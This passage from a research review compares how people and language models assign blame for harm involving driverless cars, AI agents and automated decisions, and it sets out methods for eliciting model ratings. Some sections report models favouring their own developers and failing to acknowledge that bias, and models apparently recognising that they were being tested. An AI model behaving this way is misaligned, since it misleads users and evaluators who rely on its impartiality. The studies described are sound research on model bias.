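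These results are compatible with those from the lending team. Sharing a task with an AI may reduce a person's responsibility compared with acting alone, but by less than sharing it with another person would.

### Two drivers, one mistake or two

Awad and Levine (2020) asked people to rate each driver on a separate scale, which shows whose blame changes when control is shared. In their first study, they asked 786 American participants about a car with two drivers. The main driver steers, while the second watches and can override. Either can be a human or a machine. In one kind of accident, the main driver is on a safe course, but the second overrides and swerves into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver heads towards a pedestrian and the second fails to step in.

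*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, contains the full results. Each cell below gives the main driver's mean score and then the second driver's, from 0 to 100. The scores combine blame and causal responsibility.

| Main driver | Second driver | Only the second driver errs | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21 / 84 | 74 / 74 |
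| Human | Machine | 19 / 84 | 78 / 53 |
| Machine | Human | 16 / 87 | 57 / 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 22 / 81 | 68 / 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine, whichever role the human had. Which driver had the last chance to act made little difference.

In the table, pairing a machine with a human reduces the machine's blame without adding much to the human's. A machine's score dropped from 68 beside another machine to 53 or 57 beside a human, while a human received 74 beside another human and 73 to 78 beside a machine. The slider in the lending studies can't detect this because it records only each party's share of the blame.

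The second study found the same asymmetry by comparing cars under shared control with cars that have only one driver. A machine that failed to avoid a pedestrian received a score of 76 when driving alone, and 49 or 60 when sharing control with a human who also failed. A human's score fell only from 76 to 70 or 73.

The difference between human and machine was about 17 points in each of these two studies but smaller in later ones. It was 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles, and only 2.6 when a representative sample of 2,000 Americans did. Awad and Levine warn that juries may let car makers off too lightly when both drivers err. A difference of 2.6 points is weak support for that warning, although it was statistically significant and appeared in most demographic groups. The researchers also combined ratings of the car with ratings of the company that made it, so the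 results don't show whether the car or the company benefited from the human's presence.

### A machine driving alone

A machine gets no such reduction in blame when it drives alone, and may even be blamed more. For *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) ran two studies, with 198 and 317 participants. Everyone read several stories in which a car's only driver makes a mistake and crashes. The driver was a human for some participants and a machine for others.

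Participants blamed the machine more overall in both studies, though the result for simple driving situations was inconclusive in the second. Blame depended strongly on how difficult the situation was. In the second study, average blame per story was 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

Participants in the second study considered a mistake slightly more likely when a machine was driving, which is evidence against the idea that people blamed the machine more because they expected it to drive better. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even if they don't expect machines to meet it, but have no data that could confirm this.

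In the second study by Awad and Levine, a human driving alone and a machine driving alone received the same score of 76 for failing to avoid a pedestrian. But in the bank experiments, people blamed a human more than an AI for the same conduct when the two swapped roles. One possible explanation is that theft requires intention, which people may see less of in a machine, while a driver can be at fault for a crash without intending it. This is only a guess, because no study has directly compared a crime with a driving mistake.

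### When the driver has to take over suddenly

A person who can override a machine in principle may not have time to do it. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, told 250 people about a car that has driven itself without trouble for a long time. When it meets a situation it can't handle, it signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes.

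The driver was attentive, choosing a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to take over, but held them about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones. They didn't hold daydreaming drivers less responsible than those choosing a podcast. In the researchers' statistical model, the car's responsibility rating was 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's was 56 points lower. Neither rating was higher when the driver was less able to react.

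This is partly defensible, because a driver who reads the news has given up control voluntarily, which is what Alicke's process control is about. Daydreaming is harder to call voluntary, because people who watch a machine for a long time without having to act can hardly avoid it.

### Putting the cases side by side

The table compares the shared cases with the bank theft, which is a plain loss of control, and with a car that drives itself.

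| Case | Who acted last | Is the fault known? | Could the human override? | Whom people blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI robs a bank after a vague request | AI | Yes, the AI chose the crime | Not mentioned | AI more than user |
| Machine drives alone and hits a pedestrian | Machine | Yes, the machine's | No | Machine more than passenger |
| Machine overrides a careful human driver | Machine | Yes, the machine's | Not the human's job | Machine |
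| Both err, human steering | Machine | Yes, both | Already in control | Human more than machine |
| Both err, machine steering | Human | Yes, both | Yes | Human more than machine |
| Car suddenly asks its driver to take over | Human | Yes, both | In principle | Driver more than car or maker |
| AI warns a driver, who crashes | Human | Yes, mainly the driver's | Already in control | Driver more than AI |
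| Lending team makes a mistake | Unknown | No | Not mentioned | Human more than beside a human teammate |

Who acted last is a poor predictor of whom people blame. If only one party is known to have made a mistake, people blame that party, even if it is a machine. When both erred, or when nobody knows who did, people tend to blame the human more. A possible explanation, based on Malle and colleagues' path model, is that without further information, raters can usually assume that a driver or a bank employee was both obliged and able to prevent the harm.

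The bank theft leaves less room for such assumptions, because participants know that the AI chose the crime and nothing suggests that the user noticed and let it continue. A vignette that is vague about either point turns a loss of control into a shared case, and raters may then blame the user for a lapse the researcher didn't intend to include.

The rows come from different experiments, so they can't show how much each factor matters. The override seems important in its own right, because *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* found that people blame a human more for having one, even when that person has no time to use it. A better experiment would use one story and independently vary the override and the knowledge of who was at fault.

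### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can absorb the moral and legal responsibility despite having had little control. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of its nearest human operator.

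One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe where the accident began, but chose not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

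Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver was at the wheel. Awad and Levine note that a prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges and that press coverage focused on the driver's distraction.

Elish draws on accident histories and news coverage, which can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is. The operators at Three Mile Island did make serious mistakes, and the dispute is about how much of the accident should be blamed on those mistakes.

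A recent workplace study shows how people end up in this position. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers, five of them in finance. At the finance workers' banks, software approved or rejected loans and staff explained the decisions to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker told them. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the software had misjudged these customers, but they had few ways to correct it.

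Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers have to answer for decisions they no longer make. In other workplaces, staff could override the AI's recommendation but had to justify doing so, whereas they didn't have to justify following it. Someone who knows this may see the override as less of an opportunity than an outsider would. But Lee and colleagues interviewed only the workers, so the interviews don't show that customers or employers blamed them.

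Management advice may make the problem worse. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a panel of AI experts convened by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, 72% of whom agreed that governance will fail if it treats AI agents as autonomous decision-makers. The accompanying article recommends naming a human accountable for every decision. It also recommends extending responsibility to developers and the deploying organisation, but naming a person is much easier. If that person can't inspect or stop the system, the policy makes them a moral crumple zone before anything goes wrong.

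### What would count against it

Elish claims that operators receive more blame than their control warrants, and that this protects the system and the organisations behind it. The evidence for each claim is mixed.

The results from Beckers and colleagues support the first claim, since raters did not blame drivers less even when they thought the drivers were less able to act. But in the study by Awad and Levine, participants blamed a human driver no more when the driver shared the task with a machine than with another human, so any blame taken off the machine did not shift to the human. On the second claim, participants did blame a machine and its maker less when a human was present and also made a mistake. Some mock jurors likewise shifted the AI's share of fault to users and victims when they could no longer assign it to the AI.

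Other results show the limits of the crumple zone idea. People gave a careful driver only 19 points of blame when the machine swerved into a pedestrian, so being nearby isn't enough to attract blame. In the bank story with an AI that chose to steal, the developer that had skimped on testing received far more blame than the user, so the presence of a human user doesn't protect a developer known to have been careless. A crumple zone seems to form only when the operator appears to have failed and raters don't know about, or don't think of, the mistakes made further up the chain.

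A direct test would reduce the operator's control without making the operator careless. Suppose Hearth recommends which flats to leave unheated, and each recommendation needs Dana's approval. In one version, she has three to review and can read the tenants' emails. In another, Norvane's software gives her 300, with a few seconds for each and no emails. In a third, she can't refuse any of them. Hearth makes the same mistake about flat 12 every time, and raters score Dana, Hearth and Norvane separately.

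If Elish is right, Dana's blame should stay high in the second version, and Norvane should receive less blame than it would if Hearth had acted without her. If Dana's blame fell along with her control while Norvane's rose, that would count against the idea. The researcher should also replace Hearth with a human assistant in some versions. If Dana receives just as much blame for approving the human assistant's recommendations, then people are blaming her for being the supervisor, and it matters little whether the assistant is an AI.

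## How to collect responsibility ratings from a language model

A researcher can give the heating case to a language model as well as to people, and collect thousands of answers from the model in an afternoon. Interpreting those answers is harder, because they can depend on details of the request that are irrelevant to who was at fault.

### The procedure in order

1. Choose the models and record their exact versions. Companies keep changing the model behind a name like "ChatGPT", so a study should report the dated version, the settings, any system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and whether the researcher used the chat website or the API, the interface for programs. Include some models that reason at length before answering and some that don't. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reused a healthcare vignette written for people. The reasoning models' ratings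 were close to people's on all three questions about responsibility, but the other models gave lower ratings on two of them, such as 3.23 against 3.56 on a five-point scale.

2. Use the human wording. Copy the vignette, questions and scale from the human study, and show the model only what one participant saw. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, kept most of the wording of an earlier study of trust. But their models rated a human expert and an algorithm in the same session, whereas the original study had used separate groups of people. Seeing both invites a comparison that the people never had to make.

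3. Start a fresh session for each completed questionnaire, with any memory feature switched off. A model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so a session that has already judged the user failure may judge the loss of control by comparison.

4. Randomise the order of the parties and the questions, and vary the characters' names and genders. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) examines 11,270 conflicts and finds that four models were more lenient towards women than men. They also blamed people more for the same conduct when it affected a woman, and this second effect was roughly 3 to 11 times as large. In the heating case, the tenant's gender could therefore matter more than Dana's.

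5. Record refusals, hedged replies and neutral answers. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, got 58 refusals and 44 hedged replies from 12,000 conversations. Most concerned contestable acts such as breaking the law. The ratings they recovered from hedged replies were lower than the others, so discarding those replies would have raised the averages.

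6. Repeat everything with several paraphrases, and have two people check that each one keeps the facts the same.

7. Include cases written after the training cut-off, the date after which a model's training data contains no text. Otherwise the model may be repeating published answers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models matched people's judgments on 30 known moral scenarios, but matched them less well after small changes of wording that altered the meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about equally. Those models, which include GPT-3.5, are old, but newer ones may have trained on the bank vignettes.

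Invented cases are safer than recent news for this last step. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) showed models real articles about AI companies, and two Claude models suggested in at least 23 replies that the user might be testing them. The stories all broke after the models' training cut-off, and one reply raised the possibility of "fabricated documents".

### How much the request moves the blame

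The best measurements of this instability come from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Then they changed either the story or how they asked for a verdict, and counted how often the verdict changed.

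| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Surface edit, such as adding a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Added cue for or against the narrator | 10.8% |
| Story retold from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Story alone, with no instructions | 55.0% |

Surface edits to a story changed the models' verdicts no more than asking again did. When the models judged an unchanged story three times, their verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases on average. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, even though the people in the story did the same things. Asking for the explanation before the verdict also consistently shifted the models towards holding everyone or no one at fault (20.5% of verdicts, compared with 15.2% when the verdict came first).

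The 55% is less reliable because, without instructions, the models gave free-form advice, which another model had to sort into verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of the same replies agreed only 66% of the time. But the models were clearly more lenient towards the narrator. The share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the replies contained no verdict. Asking a model for a score therefore doesn't show what it would tell someone who simply describes what happened.

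Models that reason at length also changed 19.4% of their verdicts across the different ways of asking. Altering the story changed 54% of the verdicts that held no one at fault, the least stable kind, compared with 9% of those that blamed only the other party. This is a problem for research on AI harm, where responsibility is often shared or unclear. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't show the altered stories to people, so people's verdicts might also depend on the point of view.

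### Who seems to be asking

A model's ratings also depend on what the conversation reveals about the user. Fourie and colleagues began each conversation with four neutral messages suggesting that the user worked in one of 20 professions, such as judge, teacher or debt collector. They then asked the model to rate how wrong one act was, from 0 to 100, and repeated each combination of profession and act 30 times.

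GPT-4.1-mini's average rating for breaking the law differed by 36 points between the user professions that drew the most lenient and the harshest ratings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's differed by 22 points. Gemini's average for killing was 99.5, which left less room for such differences. Some shifts matched the user's job. For example, GPT-4.1-mini rated cheating most harshly when the user was a casino pit boss.

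These gaps are between the extremes of 20 professions, so most pairs differ by less. Both models are small, and they rated bare phrases such as "breaking the law". A full vignette gives a model more information, which may reduce the effect. Still, a tenant's lawyer and a Norvane engineer who ask a chatbot about the heating case might get different answers. Leaving out the user's identity doesn't guarantee a neutral answer, because in pilot tests the models assigned the user a profession even after a generic opening.

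### Why 200 sessions are not 200 people

Two hundred sessions with one model all use the same trained system, whereas 200 people who read the heating case each have their own experiences and opinions. The model's answers differ between sessions mainly because its words are sampled partly at random. Running more sessions gives a more precise estimate of the model's average answer to the prompt used, but no information about other prompts or models.

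Suppose a model's rating of Norvane's blame has a standard deviation of 4 points between sessions with the same wording, and its average rating has a standard deviation of 6 points between paraphrases. With *P* paraphrases and *S* sessions for each, the standard error of the overall average is

SE = √(6²/P + 4²/(P × S))

A researcher who runs 200 sessions with one wording and treats them as 200 people would report a standard error of 4/√200, or about 0.3 points. The formula gives 6.0 because it also includes variation between wordings, and the one chosen may be unusual. Spreading the same 200 sessions over 20 paraphrases reduces the standard error to 1.4.

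For a claim about one model, the researcher should use the paraphrase as the unit of analysis, or the case if the claim is about many cases, and average the sessions within each unit before analysing the results. For a claim about language models in general, the unit is the model, so a study of five models has a sample size of five. Fourie and colleagues sensibly treat their two models as two separate replications, not as a sample of all models.

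Even models from different companies aren't fully independent. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another on 91% of moral verdicts, compared with 88% for people. The models agreed much more than people did about which moral principles were at stake.

Some researchers create variety by giving a model different personas. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied 800 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B. Without personas, the agents' appetite for risk varied about half as much as that of 764 people, so the researchers told each agent to be cautious, neutral or bold. Using personas is reasonable for studying how different partners interact, but the researchers chose how much variety to create, so the spread in the agents' answers can't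 show how much a population disagrees.

Low variation also inflates Cohen's d. In one experiment in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025), GPT-4o gave two job candidates average ratings of 5.17 and 4.98 on a seven-point scale. The difference is only 0.19 points, but d is 0.76, which would usually count as fairly large. It is better to report differences in scale points when comparing models with people.

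### Same verdict, different grounds

People and models can agree on a verdict for different reasons. Machidon and colleagues had three people judge each of 500 short moral cases and give reasons. The three leading models matched the majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases, but often gave different reasons.

In one case, someone asked about paying cash at a toll booth says they needn't because they stole the car. All the people and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the cases about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

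Machidon and colleagues also measured how far people and models chose the same moral principles, on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical choices). The overlap between people and models was 0.35 for everyday wrongs and 0.24 for excuses, a little lower than people's overlap with one another (0.42 and 0.27). The difference in how people and models classified excuses is better evidence that they judge differently, though the people came from a pool of just five, all from a broadly Central European background.

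In the heating case, a person and a model might both give Hearth 70 points of blame, the person because Hearth ignored a warning and the model because someone ended up in hospital. Their scores would then differ in the version without the warning email. Comparing scores across such versions is a better test than asking for reasons, because the reasons a person or model gives may not be what produced the score.

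### Do a model's internal steps follow attribution theory?

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* studies the verdicts that models give and what happens inside the models. In one of its cases, a general orders a strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader does know, and orders a soldier, who also knows, to strike that building. The model rates each person's responsibility and blame in separate questions, choosing from "high", "medium", "low" and "no". It can therefore rate the general as responsible for being the commander but assign little blame, because the general didn't know about the workers.

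The researchers put 7,639 such questions to 32 models. The best, Grok 4.3, gave the same answer as two psychology experts 58% of the time; random guessing would score 25%. Most models matched the experts' exact answers more often for responsibility than for blame, but ranked the parties better for blame. A model's ranking of who deserves more blame may therefore be more trustworthy than the amount it assigns to each party. The experts aren't ordinary raters, though, and the researchers kept only questions on which the two agreed.

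The researchers examined the internal activity of five small open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from this activity whether a party acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the harm, could prevent it and had a duty to prevent it. Accuracy for intention and duty approached 90% in three of the models, compared with 50% by chance.

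A probe might detect information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also strengthened or weakened the pattern of activity for each factor and checked whether ratings of responsibility and blame rose or fell as attribution theory predicts. For intention and duty, the ratings changed as predicted in all five models when the researchers intervened 60% or 80% of the way through the layers. Random changes of the same size did not have the same effect. The results for foresight and freedom varied between models, and the ability to prevent the harm had the least consistent influence.

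So these models use at least two of the factors that people use, and in the right direction. That doesn't show that they follow Malle and colleagues' path model, in which a duty to prevent harm matters only after a rater has judged the harm unintentional. To test this, researchers would need to check whether strengthening the pattern for duty has less effect when the harm was intentional. The weak result for the ability to prevent harm is a concern, because responsibility in loss-of-control cases depends on who could have stopped the AI. Larger models may do better.

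### When a model judges its own maker

A model that rates the heating case is assessing another AI, and if the vignette named a real company instead of Norvane, that company might be the model's own maker. Researchers can test for favouritism by changing only the company's name.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested models for bias towards their developers by asking how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. The user mentioned a possible investment in one of six AI companies, which shouldn't affect the answer. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini was slightly less favourable when the company was Google. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest without acknowledging that it had affected their estimate, so asking a model whether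 it is biased is a poor substitute for changing the company and comparing the answers.

Finke and Casper's experiment tested something closer to a judgment of responsibility. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and measured how favourable the replies were. They then compared how each company's models treated its own controversies with how they treated other companies', adjusting for how favourable each model was in general and how bad each story was. On a scale where 0 is impartial and 1 is the greatest possible favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. They found no clear evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. At each of the four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model was the least partial, which may be because it is fairer or because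 it is better at recognising a test.

The result can also depend on whether the model has been told what it is. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o strongly associated its own name with positive words on the chat website but not through the API, where no system prompt identified it. The preference returned when the system prompt identified the model as ChatGPT and reversed when it named a rival. Identified as ChatGPT, the model rated a medical chatbot's safety at 4.77 out of 7 when the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 when it ran on Gemini. Identified as Gemini, it gave ratings of 4.57 and 5.12. A researcher who uses the API without identifying the model could therefore miss a bias that affects the public.

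None of these experiments covered blame for harm done by an AI. A direct test would replace "Norvane" with the names of real developers, give the story to models from each of them, and run every combination with and without a line identifying the model. Suppose company A's model gives A 60 points of blame and B 70, while B's model gives A 66 and B 68. A's model gives A 10 points less than B, while B's model gives A only 2 points less, a difference of 8 points between the models. This could mean that A's model is biased in favour of A, that B's model is biased against A, or both. Models from a third company are needed as a reference. If they also give A 66 and B 68, A's model is most likely biased in favour of A.

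To test for favouritism towards AI in general, the researcher can replace Hearth with a human caretaker who ignores the same email. People in Carro and Lagnado's experiments blamed a human more than an AI for the same conduct, so the researcher should check whether this gap is larger for models than for people, rather than whether models blame the caretaker and Hearth equally.

The format may even determine the direction of the bias. All eight models that Bo and colleagues tested in mid-2024 rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. But when the models saw past predictions and had to bet on a human or an algorithm, they chose the algorithm more often, although the two were equally often the better predictor. A study of blame should therefore also ask the model for a decision, such as whether to dismiss the caretaker or shut down Hearth.

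Answers that look self-interested can also result from what the model was shown. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes chains of AI agents, working for different companies, that had to trace a defect to its source. In one set-up, GPT agents were right 13.4% of the time when the defect came from their own company's part of the chain, and 44.3% when it came from another company's. The gap was due to the agents' positions in the chain. The agent at the point where the defect entered saw it in the material it received, so it blamed an earlier part of the chain. When the researchers compared agents at the same position, the company made no difference.

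A model trained on text about the Hugging Face attack may assign more blame to OpenAI for reasons unrelated to the vignette. Researchers should therefore use the fictional company Norvane in the main study and test real company names separately.

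## What language models answer when a machine does harm

Nobody appears to have published a study in which both people and language models judge user failures, developer failures and losses of control. The bank experiments by Carro and Lagnado have the most suitable cases, but only people rated them. Other researchers have compared people with models on related questions, such as who is to blame when a driverless car crashes, or whether a heavy drinker is responsible for his kidney disease. None of these comparisons includes an AI that chooses a harmful method no human asked for, so any claim about how models judge a loss of control is an extrapolation.

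### Driverless cars in 2023

The most direct comparison is in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, where Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories about car crashes that other researchers had given to people. The answers date from July to November 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the results are best read as a record of how older models responded.

Study 1 repeats an experiment by Liu and Du (2022). Their 325 Chinese participants read a news report about a car that a human and an automated system drive together. In one version the human causes a fatal crash, and in the other the system does. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility from 1 to 10. Chu and colleagues gave the models the same text in Chinese, in about 90 new chat sessions for each version.

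| Rating | Rater | Machine and its maker | Human driver | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | People | 7.92 | 7.42 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Blame | GPT-4 | 9.01 | 8.30 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Causal responsibility | People | 7.90 | 7.22 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Causal responsibility | GPT-4 | 9.73 | 9.32 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Both people and GPT-4 were harsher when the machine caused the crash. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference on either question. It also chose the neutral answer of 5 more often than GPT-4 (23.6% of answers against 2.1%), especially when asked what negative feelings the crash had caused.

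GPT-4's bias in blame was more than three times as large as people's when measured by d (0.99 against 0.27), but only a little larger in points (0.71 against 0.50). This is because d divides the gap by the standard deviation of the ratings, which was about 0.72 for GPT-4 and 1.85 for people. Dividing GPT-4's gap by people's standard deviation instead gives 0.38. For causal responsibility, d is misleading, because GPT-4's d is twice people's although its gap in points is smaller.

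Even the difference in points between GPT-4's gap in blame and people's may be due to chance. With about 160 people reading each version, the 95% confidence interval for people's gap is roughly 0.1 to 0.9 points, which includes GPT-4's 0.71. Study 1 therefore supports the claim that GPT-4's gap was in the same direction as people's, but not that it was larger.

### Crashes that were nobody's fault

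For Study 2, Chu and colleagues used four accidents from Hidalgo and colleagues (2021), who had asked Americans to judge the same events with either a human or a machine in the main role. In two of them, a pedestrian or a dog runs in front of the car, and a falling tree causes the other two. The driver has bad luck but makes no mistake.

Hidalgo and colleagues' participants judged a driverless car's action as more harmful, more intentional and less morally right than a human driver's, and held the car more responsible. The models' ratings matched only part of this pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 rated the car's action 0.08 higher than the human driver's for harm, but 0.08 lower for both moral rightness and intention. It rated the car as less responsible than the human driver in the two accidents involving a tree. GPT-3.5 did so in all four accidents, by 0.07 on average.

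The models' explanations repeated the standard claim that driverless cars "do not possess intentions or consciousness", and added that developers and operators should share the responsibility. Chu and colleagues couldn't get the original human data, so they compared only the direction of the differences, not their size.

Study 3 used a new story, to reduce the chance that people's answers to it were in the models' training data. When a car suddenly changes lane, a supermarket's delivery vehicle swerves to avoid it, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian. The delivery vehicle is either driven by a human or fully automated. This time, Chu and colleagues collected answers from 259 Chinese participants and both models in the same month, with 117 sessions per model for each version.

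| Rater | Blame for machine and its maker | Blame for human driver | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

Chu and colleagues describe this as a bias against machines, which people and models share. One could equally describe GPT-4 as lenient towards an unlucky person. On average, it blamed the machine and its maker almost exactly as much as people did, and its gap was twice as large as theirs because it blamed the human driver much less.

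It isn't clear how much of that leniency comes from the model, because Chu and colleagues prompted the models in English, whereas the human raters were Chinese. GPT-4's blame ratings for the human driver also fell from 8.30 in Study 1, where the driver had caused the crash, to 3.80 here, while people's ratings fell less, from 7.42 to 5.24. GPT-4's ratings may depend more than people's on whether somebody had an excuse, although the two studies used different stories and languages.

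### What happens when the maker is in the question

Studies 1 and 3 can't show how much blame the AI itself received. Raters of the human version judged "the driver", but raters of the machine version judged "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together. Someone who considers software blameless could still give a high score because of the manufacturer. The comparison therefore mixes the difference between a machine and a human with the difference between a company and an individual.

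In Study 2, which asked about the car alone, the models tended to hold the machine less responsible than the human. Bad luck can't explain the change of direction, because the crash in Study 3 was also bad luck. Chu and colleagues suggest that the models took developers' responsibility into account only when the question left developers out. This is plausible, but Study 2 also asked a vaguer question ("Do you think the driver is responsible for the action?"), while the other studies asked about blame and causation. A clean test would use one crash and ask about the car in some sessions, the manufacturer in others and both in the rest.

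People in Hidalgo and colleagues' research held the driverless car more responsible even when it was the only party in the question. So people and these two models disagreed most clearly about the machine considered by itself, which is also what matters most in a loss of control. If newer models behave the same way, they should give the bank-robbing AI less than the 74 points of blame that Carro and Lagnado's participants gave it, and the developer correspondingly more. But the AI in the bank story considers several options and chooses a crime, whereas a car that meets a falling tree has no alternative to weigh. The models' remark that cars don't have intentions might not apply to an AI that writes down a plan.

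### Responsible, but no worse off for it

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026) tested 12 much newer models in 19 configurations, with seven of the models run both with and without extended reasoning. The cases involve patients rather than machines. Two people need the same kidney, and one of them has damaged their health by drinking, taking drugs, smoking or eating badly. The researchers compared the models' answers with those people gave in an earlier study by Chan and colleagues.

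| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient responsible for the harmful behaviour? (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Would it be unfair to decide by that behaviour? (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Give the kidney to the other patient | 67.6% | 9.4% with reasoning, 24.7% without |

On average, the models assign practically the same responsibility for the behaviour as people do. But two thirds of people would give a kidney to the patient who had lived more healthily, while most models would nearly always decide at random. Rewording the random option, for instance as flipping a coin, did not change this.

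When models rated the patient highly responsible but still chose randomly, most of their written reasoning first acknowledged that responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. Exceptions to the overall pattern included Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose the healthier-living patient, and GPT-5.4-mini, which gave the kidney to the patient with the harmful habit about a fifth of the time, a choice only 3.2% of people made.

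There are good reasons to doubt that a model would treat AI harms in the same way and, for example, agree that Norvane was responsible for the tenant's hypothermia but refuse to recommend that Norvane suffer for it. Denying someone a kidney may kill them and does nothing for anyone they have harmed, whereas damages cost a company money and compensate the victim. The models also appealed to equal treatment of two people in equal need, and a dispute between a tenant and a software company has no such pair. The result does show that a model's responsibility rating can't be taken as its answer about what should be done.

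When the question was whether the patient was at *fault* for not getting the kidney, the models agreed much less readily than people did. Even the models with extended reasoning showed this gap, though they had matched people on all the questions about responsibility. The fault question used a seven-point scale and the earlier ones a five-point scale, so the change of word may not account for the whole difference. Still, agreement on who is "responsible" for an AI's actions shouldn't be reported as agreement on who is to blame.

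### What a party could have known

The same researchers varied what the patient knew about the risks. Some patients knew, some did not know but could easily have found out, and some neither knew nor could easily have found out. People's answers hardly changed. The models assigned similar responsibility and fault to the first two groups of patients but far less to the third.

This difference may matter a great deal for AI harm, because developers often say they could not have known what their systems would do. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people blamed a developer that had ignored its test results about as much as one that had not tested properly. Models would probably do the same, since they didn't excuse patients who could easily have found out. But if the kidney results carry over, models will be more forgiving than people of a developer that tested carefully and found nothing, like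 Norvane in the loss-of-control version of the heating case. Nobody has tested this, and models may expect more of a company than of a patient.

Only one part of the kidney study involves harm from an AI. In three additional versions, another person, an AI agent or an unspecified third party had told the patient that the behaviour was safe. Only language models judged these versions. They treated the misinformed patients much like those with no access to information, and it made almost no difference who had misinformed them.

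In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, models excused patients misled by an AI, but they rated only the patient. They could consistently have blamed the AI or its developer as well, so the paper's concern that such models may be making allowances for other systems' errors doesn't follow from the answers. The answers do suggest that a model wouldn't judge users more harshly for trusting an AI instead of a person. This matters for careless users, whom a court or an insurer might consider foolish for believing a chatbot.

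### Trying, and actually contributing

When a team fails, people assign responsibility by considering how hard each member tried and how hard they could have tried. Models seem to assign it mainly by how much each member actually contributed. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) found this with three models that assigned responsibility and rewards in a collaborative task. *Actual or counterfactual?* (Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to ten models from three companies and found that people's and models' judgements differed when the team failed but not when it succeeded.

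Studies of AI harm are about failures, and in many of these the humans' contribution is something they did not do. Dana, who ignores Hearth's alert at midnight, plays no part in switching off the heating, but she could have stopped it. A rater who looks at actual contributions will blame Hearth more, relative to Dana, than one who asks what Dana could have done. By this reasoning, models should put more of the blame on the AI in a loss of control than people do.

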